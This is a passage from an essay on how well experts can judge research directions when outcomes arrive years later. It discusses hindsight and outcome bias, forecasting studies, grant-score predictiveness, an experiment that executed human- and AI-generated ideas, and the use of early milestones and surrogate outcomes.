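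Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to protect people from it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was about as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in those that didn't. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that reconstructing how things looked beforehand might help.

### Outcome bias

Suppose everyone agrees, both before and after the outcome, that the direction had a 30% chance of success. They may still think better of the advice if the direction succeeded. This is *outcome bias*, which differs from hindsight bias because it affects how people rate a decision even when their estimate of the odds hasn't changed.

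To isolate the effect of knowing the outcome, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave people all the information that the decision maker had. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the average gap was 0.70 points.

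Seven of the eight students whom the experimenters asked said that the outcome should not count, but those seven still gave higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well. In other experiments in the series, people also rated successful decision makers as more competent or were more willing to let them decide on their behalf. The researcher risks making the same mistake if she decides whether to consult the adviser again based on how the last project went.

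A much larger replication found the same thing as the original study of twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient himself had made the decision, the effect was smaller (d = 0.77). Both effects are larger than in the original, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer to the same case. No group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it is unclear whether successes raise the ratings or failures lower them.

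Most of these participants, unlike the students, thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (d = 0.64).

Information about the rejected option can also bias judgment. In an experiment with money gambles, Baron and Hershey told people what the other choice would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated a decision about 10 points higher when the chosen gamble won than when it lost. When the decision maker had turned down the riskier gamble, people rated that choice about 5 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won. A funder who tracks rejected directions will learn something useful about an adviser from a hundred cases, but may therefore judge any single case less fairly.

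Baron and Hershey's account of outcome bias is consistent with the calculation at the start of this section, in which a success raised the probability of a good adviser from 50% to 75%. They treat an outcome as a legitimate clue when the adviser may have known something that the person judging them does not, or when it helps to estimate the odds in a series of similar decisions. The researcher can therefore treat a success as some evidence that the adviser sees things she can't. But if she already knows everything the adviser knew, including the odds, the outcome gives her no further reason to call this particular piece of advice good or bad.

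### Verdicts that change

So far, we have assumed that year five settles whether the direction succeeded. In science even that verdict can change later, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos built a theory of scientific progress around this fact. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he argued that scientists work within *research programmes* rather than testing theories one at a time. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. It is progressive while the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when they only explain away what is already known.

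One of Lakatos's examples is the chemist William Prout's idea, from 1815, that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute it. In the twentieth century, scientists found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, each with a weight close to a whole number. An adviser who recommended Prout's programme would have looked wrong for about a century. Lakatos concluded that there is no "instant rationality" in science, meaning that a reasonable person need not give up a programme because of any single experiment, since the programme may still recover.

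Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that such a standard gives no advice. If a degenerating programme can always recover, it never gives anyone a reason to stop. Lakatos could add a time limit, but any limit would be arbitrary, because the recovery might come just after it. If the researcher may wait five years for a result, it isn't obvious why she shouldn't wait six.

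Lakatos accepted much of this. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), he replied that his standard is for appraising programmes, not for telling individual scientists what to do. A scientist may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, so long as they admit how badly it is doing and how risky it is to stay. But he also thought that journals could refuse to publish the work and foundations could refuse to fund it.

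The reply only half succeeds. A foundation that withdraws its money because of an appraisal is treating the appraisal as advice, so it still faces Feyerabend's question about when to stop. It can answer by setting a limit based on costs, without claiming that recovery is impossible. Such a limit is not arbitrary merely because it is sometimes wrong, but the foundation needs to estimate how likely a recovery is and what else the money could do, and Lakatos's standard provides neither estimate.

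Citations give some idea of how late recognition can come. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) studied 22 million papers from more than a century to find "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little attention for years and then a great deal. To score a paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in its first year to those in its most-cited year. For each year up to that peak, they subtract the paper's actual citations from the line's value and divide the result by the actual citations, or by 1 if there were none. The score is the sum of these yearly results.

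A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years follows the line exactly and scores 0. A paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10 scores 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90. Ke and colleagues found that papers range continuously from prompt to very late recognition, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest. In many cases the recognition came from a different discipline. A 1958 paper on making graphite oxide, for instance, became heavily cited about half a century later, when physicists and chemists began working on graphene.

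These figures don't measure how often a failed direction recovers, because citations measure attention rather than value, and a paper that will be recognized late looks the same for now as one with little value. But late recognition weakens the evidence from an apparent failure. Suppose that only two thirds of the directions that will eventually succeed have visibly done so by year five. At that point, 20% of the good adviser's directions have visibly succeeded, compared with about 7% of the poor adviser's. A success still raises the probability that the adviser is good to 75%, but an apparent failure now lowers it only to 46%, and it takes fifteen apparent failures in a row, instead of nine, to bring it below 10%.

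### What the researcher can still learn

The researcher can learn much more from the outcome in year five if someone recorded the adviser's reasons at the time. Suppose the adviser recommended the direction because a new instrument would detect a signal that older ones missed, and the signal would be strong enough to settle an open question. The direction fails, and she checks both claims. She finds that the instrument worked but the signal was too weak to settle the question. That finding is true whether the adviser was skilled or guessing, and it is useful to anyone who plans to study the signal.

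She needs the reasons in writing because nobody can be trusted to remember them. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. An adviser who relies on memory may sincerely recall having doubts about the signal all along.

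Fischhoff thought this does lasting damage to learning. People use past events to test their ideas about how the world works, and if nothing in the past seems surprising, they find little reason to change those ideas. If the researcher has the adviser's original reasons, she can see that the adviser expected a strong signal and was wrong.

She should still be careful about what she concludes from this, because the project can fail for some other cause even if a reason is correct. She also can't count each reason as a separate test of the adviser, since one misunderstanding of the physics may make several of them wrong at once.

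## How well do experts judge when feedback is slow?

The researcher's adviser may have worked in the field for twenty years and has probably learned something in that time. The obvious way to measure how much advisers learn would be to follow a few hundred research directions, both recommended and rejected, for five years or more. Nobody seems to have done this, so the evidence comes from related cases, such as simulated companies, political forecasts, grant reviews and an experiment in which researchers carried out other people's ideas.

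### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under great time pressure, while Daniel Kahneman studied how often intuition goes wrong. They set out to write about their differences and found, to their surprise, that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) starts from the idea that intuition is recognition. Something in a situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, which supplies an answer. This works only if the environment contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and if the expert can learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

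Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases and found a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. People who pick shares don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed its price up.

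An environment can be predictable in this sense and still involve a lot of chance. Kahneman and Klein count poker as predictable because players can learn to recognise a favourable bet, even though many favourable bets lose. So the high failure rate of research directions doesn't prove that nobody can be good at choosing them.

The adviser clearly fails the second condition, having seen only 20 outcomes after ten years. We don't know whether research directions meet the first. If nothing visible at the start of a direction indicates how valuable it will be, faster feedback wouldn't help the adviser learn to predict its value.

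Most professionals meet the conditions for some parts of their job and not for others. Kahneman and Klein report that a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise in astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, but not in stockbrokers, personnel selectors or intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. It fits Nanda's distinction between tactical and strategic taste.

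### Confidence without accuracy

As a young man in the Israeli army in the mid-1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt that he knew each one and could predict their performance in training and eventually in combat. The officer school then sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

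This is one man's recollection, not an experiment. It is useful here because he did get feedback, in the form of statistics on many candidates, which is more than the researcher's adviser will ever get, and it still didn't change how sure he felt about the next case.

Kahneman and Klein attribute confidence largely to how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality. Experts therefore can't tell from the feeling of confidence alone whether it comes from skill. Several weak pieces of evidence from the same source fit together very well. An adviser who has heard from three colleagues that a new instrument is promising may feel sure of it, even if all three heard it at the same talk.

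Experts can be overconfident when their expertise is fractionated, meaning they are skilled at some tasks in their field but not others. Financial professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which gives them good reason to be confident about those. Feedback on their long-term judgements is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so they don't develop the same skill at making them but are still confident about them.

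Klein's experts seemed less prone to judging matters outside their competence. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, often refuse to do so. Kahneman and Klein connect this refusal with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, but people who advise on research directions have none of these.

Experts also tend to be inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. One reason is that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality-test profiles and fitted a statistical model to each clinician's answers. On new cases,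 the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the clinician's cues consistently.

Such a rule needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Research directions offer none of these, so the researcher can't replace her adviser with a rule and has to work with someone who may well give a different answer next month.

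### Kind and wicked environments

Early in the twentieth century, a New York physician became known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He believed that the tongue showed the disease early, so he felt patients' tongues on his ward rounds. The patients he picked out did fall ill, because he was infecting them with his unwashed hands.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce *wicked* learning environments, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *kind* environments, feedback is accurate, plentiful and clearly linked to the judgement it concerns. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) made the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which people learn with the one in which they act. An environment is still kind if the two settings differ only through random error, but it is wicked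 if they differ systematically, as when one group of cases never appears in the learning setting.

More cases reduce random error but may not reduce a systematic mismatch. Seeing another hundred patients, for example, would only have made the typhoid physician more confident.

On this definition, slow feedback is not wicked in itself. An adviser whose results arrive late but are accurate can still learn from them as anyone else would, but has fewer to learn from. Research advice is wicked for other reasons, mainly that rejected directions go untested and that a recommendation can bring about its own success.

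Hogarth and colleagues also list the *hot stove effect*, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and so never learn that it usually goes well. Suppose an adviser recommends building a large shared dataset, the project fails, and the adviser stops recommending datasets. If datasets are usually a good bet, the adviser won't discover the mistake, because no more results will come in. An adviser who overrates datasets, by contrast, will keep recommending them and can learn from seeing them fail. Advisers will therefore tend to become too pessimistic about some kinds of direction, and more experience won't necessarily correct this.

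### Experiments with delayed results

Outside the laboratory, the effects of delay are hard to separate from those of other things that make judgement difficult. Experimenters can control most of these other things in simulated companies and economies.

In John Sterman's 1989 paper *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making*, participants ordered factories and equipment to meet demand in a simulated economy. They had complete information about how the economy worked and everything that had happened in it so far, yet the overwhelming majority produced large and costly swings. This can happen because new plant takes time to arrive. A player who sees demand exceed capacity orders more, orders again while the shortage continues, and then receives all of it at once.

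Practice improves judgment under slow feedback less than one would hope. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had 122 students, most of them studying management at MIT, launch a new product in a simulated market five times. Each time, the students set a price and a target for production capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. New capacity took an average of four quarters to arrive.

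Between rounds, the experimenters changed how strongly customers' word of mouth drove sales and how soon customers needed a replacement. When word of mouth is strong and the product lasts a long time, sales shoot up and then collapse, and the students fell furthest short of what was possible in these markets. Their average results improved over the five rounds, but experience did not reduce the harm done by the more difficult markets. Paich and Sterman had argued beforehand that students who came to understand the market would improve most where it was hardest, whereas students who only remembered figures from earlier rounds would improve about equally everywhere. The results look like the second kind of learning, which helps only when the next situation is very similar.

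Paich and Sterman kept the delay fixed, so their experiment can't show how much harm it did. Diehl (1989) varied the delay in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*. Participants tried to keep a stock at the right level while their own actions also disturbed it, and Diehl changed both the strength of this side effect and the time it took to appear. Stronger side effects made performance worse, but he could not show any effect of the length of the delay. These were early results from an unfinished study, and an effect may have gone undetected. Still, they are a reason not to blame delay for every failure in this kind of task.

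The clearest evidence that delay itself matters comes from *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2022), which reports two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both experienced managers and members of the general public towards strategies that pay off quickly, even where a slower strategy would have paid more. Delay and uncertainty also led people to stick with the strategy they initially believed in, and the managers were more confident in their initial beliefs. When the simulated firm worked differently than the managers expected, they did worse than people without their experience.

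Both findings are bad news for the researcher. An adviser who has learned under delay may favour directions that produce a publishable result in a year over ones that take five. If the researcher's direction depends on a new method, the adviser's long experience with the old ones could be a disadvantage.

A computer simulation suggests that delay can harm learning when the learner misjudges how long it is. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) tested four learning rules, from simple to sophisticated, on dividing resources between activities. All four reliably found the best division when they assumed the correct delay, but when they assumed the wrong one, they learned much more slowly and often kept shifting between divisions or settled on a worse one. An adviser who thinks a strategy shows its value after two years, when it really takes five, will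 make the same kind of mistake, crediting this year's success to the advice given two years ago instead of the advice given five years ago.

Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec (2021) concluded that people do poorly on these tasks because of how they behave, not simply because the tasks are hard. Their paper, *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?*, reports a series of experiments that tested several explanations, including that participants did as well as anyone could with what they knew. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997, found that task complexity usually had a significant effect on performance, but that no single measure of how people think or learn explained who did well.

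More outcomes may not be the best remedy, either. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, participants managed simulated software projects. Those who received *cognitive feedback*, meaning information about how the parts of the task relate to each other and to their own decisions, did best, followed by those who got guidance in advance. This agrees with the earlier point that people can learn more from an adviser's recorded reasons than from the result alone.

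The delays in these experiments were measured in simulated quarters, so they lasted only minutes or hours of real time. This is less of a weakness when the delay is counted in decisions, because Paich and Sterman's students had about four decisions awaiting results, compared with the adviser's 20. But no participant waited five real years, during which they might have forgotten why they made a choice or changed jobs.

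### Forecasts over years and decades

In the best-known study of expert forecasts, Philip Tetlock asked 284 political and economic experts over many years to estimate the probabilities of future events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts' long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of attentive newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude from this that the task is impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to foresee. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, in which case the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody could say how.

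The claim that experts forecast no better than chance goes further than Tetlock's 2005 data. If experts and newspaper readers do equally well, expertise adds nothing, but both groups might still do much better than chance. The forecasts also covered shorter periods than people tend to assume. Tetlock told Muehlhauser that "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, and no 25-year forecasts had. Long-term forecasts were less accurate than those for one or two years, but the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected from how people describe the finding.

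Some of the longer forecasts have since come due. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. A plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes many years and leaves traces that a specialist can recognise, while borders often move after a sudden collapse. So expertise can still help over a long horizon if something visible at the start has a stable connection with the outcome, which is Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

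Older forecasts can be checked because their dates have already passed, but individual examples can be picked to support either side. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 prediction that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Someone who thinks long-range forecasting is hopeless can find equally good examples of failed predictions. Muehlhauser therefore looked for systematic collections of old forecasts and commissioned a new study of one, but the results were disappointing.

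Vague wording and missing data were only part of the trouble. The forecasters had rarely given probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration.

The earlier forecasts also usually had no simple baseline to compare them with. Predicting in 1980 that the population would keep growing took no skill, and a straight line through the previous twenty years might have done as well as the experts. Tetlock avoided this problem by offering fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same, so he knew how often random guessing would succeed. Muehlhauser also doubts that the earlier forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, no one involved in even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the results.

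*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports surprisingly good results compared with the evidence above. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence analysts' reports and found good calibration and discrimination. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence; they hedged more than they needed to. These results are hard to reconcile with Shanteau's list, which put intelligence analysts among the professions with little expertise.

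| Record | How far ahead | Who chose the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts, 2005 | mostly 1 to 5 years | the experimenter | no better than newspaper readers at long range |
| Tetlock and colleagues, 2023 | 5, 10 and 25 years | the experimenters | specialists ahead on one of two topics |
| Mandel and Barnes | mostly months | the analysts, in the course of their work | good calibration and discrimination |
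| Open Philanthropy | 13% for four years or more | the forecasters | reasonable calibration, weak discrimination |

The forecast horizon explains some of the difference. Much less can happen in six months than in five years, and a specialist who follows a country daily knows which events are already under way. But it can't explain all of the difference, because most of the Open Philanthropy forecasts also covered fairly short periods, and their discrimination was weak.

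The choice of question probably matters as much. An intelligence report contains the forecasts its author thought worth making, and many may be fairly safe. Mandel and Barnes found that discrimination was worse on the harder forecasts. Tetlock wanted questions that experts could get wrong, and he asked each expert about countries both inside and outside their specialism. The amount of effort also differed. The analysts' forecasts were part of a report that was their main work, while most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts took a few minutes at most.

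The researcher's question is unfavourable to expert judgement on nearly every point. It concerns outcomes five years away, she chose it because she finds it difficult, and there is no agreed measure of success. The one advantage is that the adviser can spend a week on it.

### Grant scores and later output

Science funders judge thousands of proposals before the results are known. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panels of researchers score each application, and most of the money goes to those with the best scores. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, followed more than 130,000 funded grants from 1980 to 2008. Better scores went with better results, even after allowing for the applicants' earlier publications and institutions. A funded grant with a score one standard deviation worse led on average to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents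 that built on the work.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*. They focused on the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20%, the range in which panels have to choose when money is short. Within that group, the scores barely distinguished the more productive grants from the less productive.

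The two papers disagree less than they seem to. A 15% difference in average citations can be real and important to a funder who supports thousands of projects, but it is little help in predicting how any single project will do, because results vary enormously from grant to grant.

The other reason is that both papers could see only part of the range. If r is the correlation between score and outcome over all applications, and u is the spread of the scores among the selected applications divided by their spread among all of them, then the correlation within the selected group is

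r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

This assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter throughout. If scores follow a normal distribution and a funder takes the best 20%, u is about 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 among all applications then shrinks to

0.4 × 0.47 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.22) ≈ 0.20

A panel with moderately good judgement looks weak when people study only its winners. Li and Agha's percentages may likewise understate the difference between a typical winner and a typical loser, because one standard deviation among funded grants is smaller than one among all applications. Nobody can check this, because the rejected applications never received the money. Citations are also an imperfect measure of success, since reviewers and later readers may both prefer fashionable topics.

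The researcher is in the situation that Fang and colleagues studied, because she has already discarded her obviously bad ideas and is asking about one that survived. An adviser who is very good at spotting hopeless directions may still be little help in choosing between two respectable ones.

### Ideas before and after execution

Grant studies leave open whether good scores identify good ideas or good applicants, who would have done well with any idea. Separating the two requires assigning ideas at random, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how to get computers to handle human language. Each researcher carried out an idea that wasn't their own. Human experts came up with 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, generated the other 24. The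 researchers could choose a topic but not the idea, and didn't know whether a person or the AI system had produced it.

They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the datasets but not the method. Other experts had already scored the ideas as written proposals, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects, also without knowing their origin.

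| Score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the reviewers preferred the AI system's ideas to the human ones on every measure. Afterwards they preferred the human ideas on every measure, though this difference could be due to chance if each project counts as a single case. Most of the differences become significant when all 181 reviews are counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The firmer finding is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

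Reviewers may be stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal, and the drop of 0.63 in the overall score for human ideas suggests that they were. But stricter reviewing would have affected both the human and AI ideas, so it can't explain the difference between them. The changes that people made along the way can't explain it either. Six AI ideas had called for human judges to evaluate the results, and the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

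Si and colleagues also read the reviewers' comments and found that reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that the score depended entirely on how the experiments turned out. Reviewers who saw the results noticed poor performance, missing comparisons and high computing costs. These problems aren't visible in a proposal, but we might expect an experienced adviser to anticipate some of them.

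The rankings within each group are most relevant to the researcher. Among the human ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16. Among the AI ideas, it was −0.09 for overall scores and −0.32 for excitement, so the AI proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended, if anything, to be rated less exciting once finished.

The correlation of 0.16 is weak evidence that reviewers could hardly tell which ideas would work out, because it comes from just 19 projects. A standard 95% interval around it runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, which includes both useless and quite good judgement. Each score also averages only a few reviewers' opinions, and their disagreement pushes any correlation towards zero.

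The study is also narrow. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, chosen so that one person could finish in three months, and the "outcome" was another set of opinions. It shows how people judge an idea before anyone has tried it, but doesn't test five-year directions. The result for machine-written ideas applies to a model that is two years old, though the findings about the human reviewers depend less on the model.

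A smaller study found something similar. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 pairs of ideas, each with one version that had been carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature didn't prevent this. An untested rewrite isn't necessarily worse, but a text can apparently be improved without any new evidence that the idea works.

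### What weak judgement is worth

None of these studies measures how well experienced advisers choose research directions, but together they suggest that such an adviser probably does somewhat better than chance, though probably not very much better. A correlation of 0.2 between the adviser's ratings and the eventual value of a direction is a reasonable figure to try, but it is only a guess.

Suppose value follows a normal distribution, the top 30% of directions count as successes, and the adviser's ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with value. If the researcher picks at random, she succeeds 30% of the time. If the adviser rates ten directions and she takes the highest-rated one, its rating will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and its value 0.2 × 1.54 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations above the mean. Her chance of success rises to about 41%, or about 54% if the correlation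 is 0.4. These are large gains from one conversation. With only two directions to choose between, however, a correlation of 0.2 raises her chance to just 34%.

The adviser may not know how weak the judgement is. Someone who feels certain about the best of the ten, and calls it 80% likely to succeed, would overestimate its chances by about 40 percentage points. But Mandel and Barnes's analysts and Open Philanthropy's staff both stated probabilities that were roughly right, which suggests that Kahneman and Klein's distrust of felt confidence doesn't apply to every probability people write down. However, most of those forecasts covered less than four years and concerned events that somebody could check. Nobody has shown that people who advise on research directions are equally well calibrated about what will prove valuable in five years.

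## How much can early signs say about the final outcome?

The researcher will get her first news well before the five years are up. If her direction depends on the new instrument and its signal, she can find out within six months whether the instrument works, and within a year whether the signal is strong enough to use, while she still has time to stop.

The adviser's 30% might break down into three predictions. The instrument has an 80% chance of working. If it works, the signal has a 60% chance of settling an open question. If the signal settles the question, the answer has a 62.5% chance of proving valuable.

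0.8 × 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.30

Her chance of success rises to 37.5% once the instrument works, and to 62.5% if the signal is also strong. If either one fails, the plan cannot succeed, but she has saved at least one of her two years.

However, the last prediction takes as long to check as the original question, and it is the one that needs strategic judgement. An adviser may be excellent at predicting whether instruments will work but have little idea which answers other scientists will care about.

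### The milestone calculation

Most early signs are less conclusive than a broken instrument, because good directions sometimes miss a milestone and poor ones sometimes reach it. An early sign is evidence that a direction is good only if the sign is more likely when the direction is good than when it is poor.

Suppose 80% of good directions pass a certain milestone in their first year, and 40% of poor ones do. Of 100 directions like the researcher's, 30 are good and 24 of those pass, while 70 are poor and 28 of those pass. If hers passes, the chance that it is good is

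24 / (24 + 28) ≈ 46%

If her direction fails the early test, it is one of 48 that fail, 6 of which are good, so the chance that hers is good is 12.5%. Even if it passes, it is still more likely to fail in the end than to succeed.

Now suppose funders start paying for the milestone and teams start aiming at it. A team with a poor direction can pass by picking an easier test case, or by adjusting the method until one demonstration works, without improving the direction. If 70% of poor directions now pass, the chance that a passing direction is good is only 24 / (24 + 49), or about 33%.

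| Who aims at the milestone | Good directions that pass | Poor directions that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Chance of success after a failure | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Teams with poor directions | 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% | 1% |
| All teams | 95% | 70% | 37% | 7% | 8% |

The last column uses the uncertainty term of the Brier score, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 before the milestone. In the first row, it becomes 0.249 after a pass and 0.109 after a failure, for an average of about 0.182, 13% lower than before. When only the poor directions improve their pass rate, the milestone becomes almost useless for predicting the outcome. When everyone aims at it, most directions pass, so only a failure is strong evidence about the outcome.

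Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Passing three independent milestones like the one in the first row would raise the researcher's estimate from 30% to 77%.

Getting the 80% and the 40% is harder. To know what share of poor directions pass, somebody has to record the milestones of many directions and then wait to see which ones turn out to be poor. The early sign lets the researcher decide sooner, but learning how much to trust it still requires waiting for final outcomes.

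### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers face this problem when they test a drug meant to prevent deaths years from now. They often measure a *surrogate outcome* instead, such as tumour size, which changes sooner.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can stand in for the final outcome. Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must tell us nothing more about what happens in the end. With A for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome,

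P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

So among patients whose tumours shrank by half, those who took the drug must live as long, on average, as those who didn't.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways the criterion can fail to hold. Part of the treatment's effect may bypass the surrogate, or an unobserved factor may influence both the surrogate and the final outcome.

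Early milestones in research can mislead in two ways. First, they may miss differences that matter later. Two directions may each produce a publishable paper in the first year, even though one later opens up a new field and the other has nothing left to find. Second, capable teams may pass milestones and succeed at whatever they work on. The field's past records would then show a link between milestones and success that came from the teams' ability, and readers could mistake it for evidence about the direction.

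Cardiologists learned in the 1980s how badly an early sign can mislead. Patients who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It compared only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the early sign was good in both groups. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

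The irregular beats were a real warning sign, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also harmed the heart in ways that the count of irregular beats didn't show. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate (here, the count of irregular beats) that normally goes with better outcomes, yet makes the final outcome worse.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) estimates a treatment's long-term effect from many short-term outcomes combined. Using many leaves fewer ways for the treatment to affect the long-term outcome without changing any of them. The paper first fits a model to older data, where both kinds of outcome are known, to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term ones. It then applies the model to a new experiment and compares the average predictions for people who did and didn't receive the treatment. The difference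 is the estimated long-term effect.

They tested this on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

Precision improves even though the early data contain less information, because the prediction leaves out many things that affect whether someone has a job in year nine but have nothing to do with the training. The same could be true of research advice. If a milestone captures everything the choice of direction contributes, it is better evidence about the advice than the outcome in year five, which also depends on four more years of luck and execution.

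That condition is very hard to meet, and it is one of three assumptions that *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists for the method. The people who received the treatment must be comparable with those who didn't, after allowing for known differences. The short-term outcomes must together meet Prentice's criterion. The link between short-term and long-term outcomes must also be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. The last assumption may well fail for research directions, because a milestone that was hard to reach with old instruments may be easy to reach with new ones.

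### Early results on online platforms

Online platforms have unusually good data on how often early results mislead, because the larger ones run more than 10,000 experiments a year and can let a few continue for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. Most thought that an effect that looks good in the short run rarely turns out to be bad in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision about whether to launch a change as two months of data 95% of the time.

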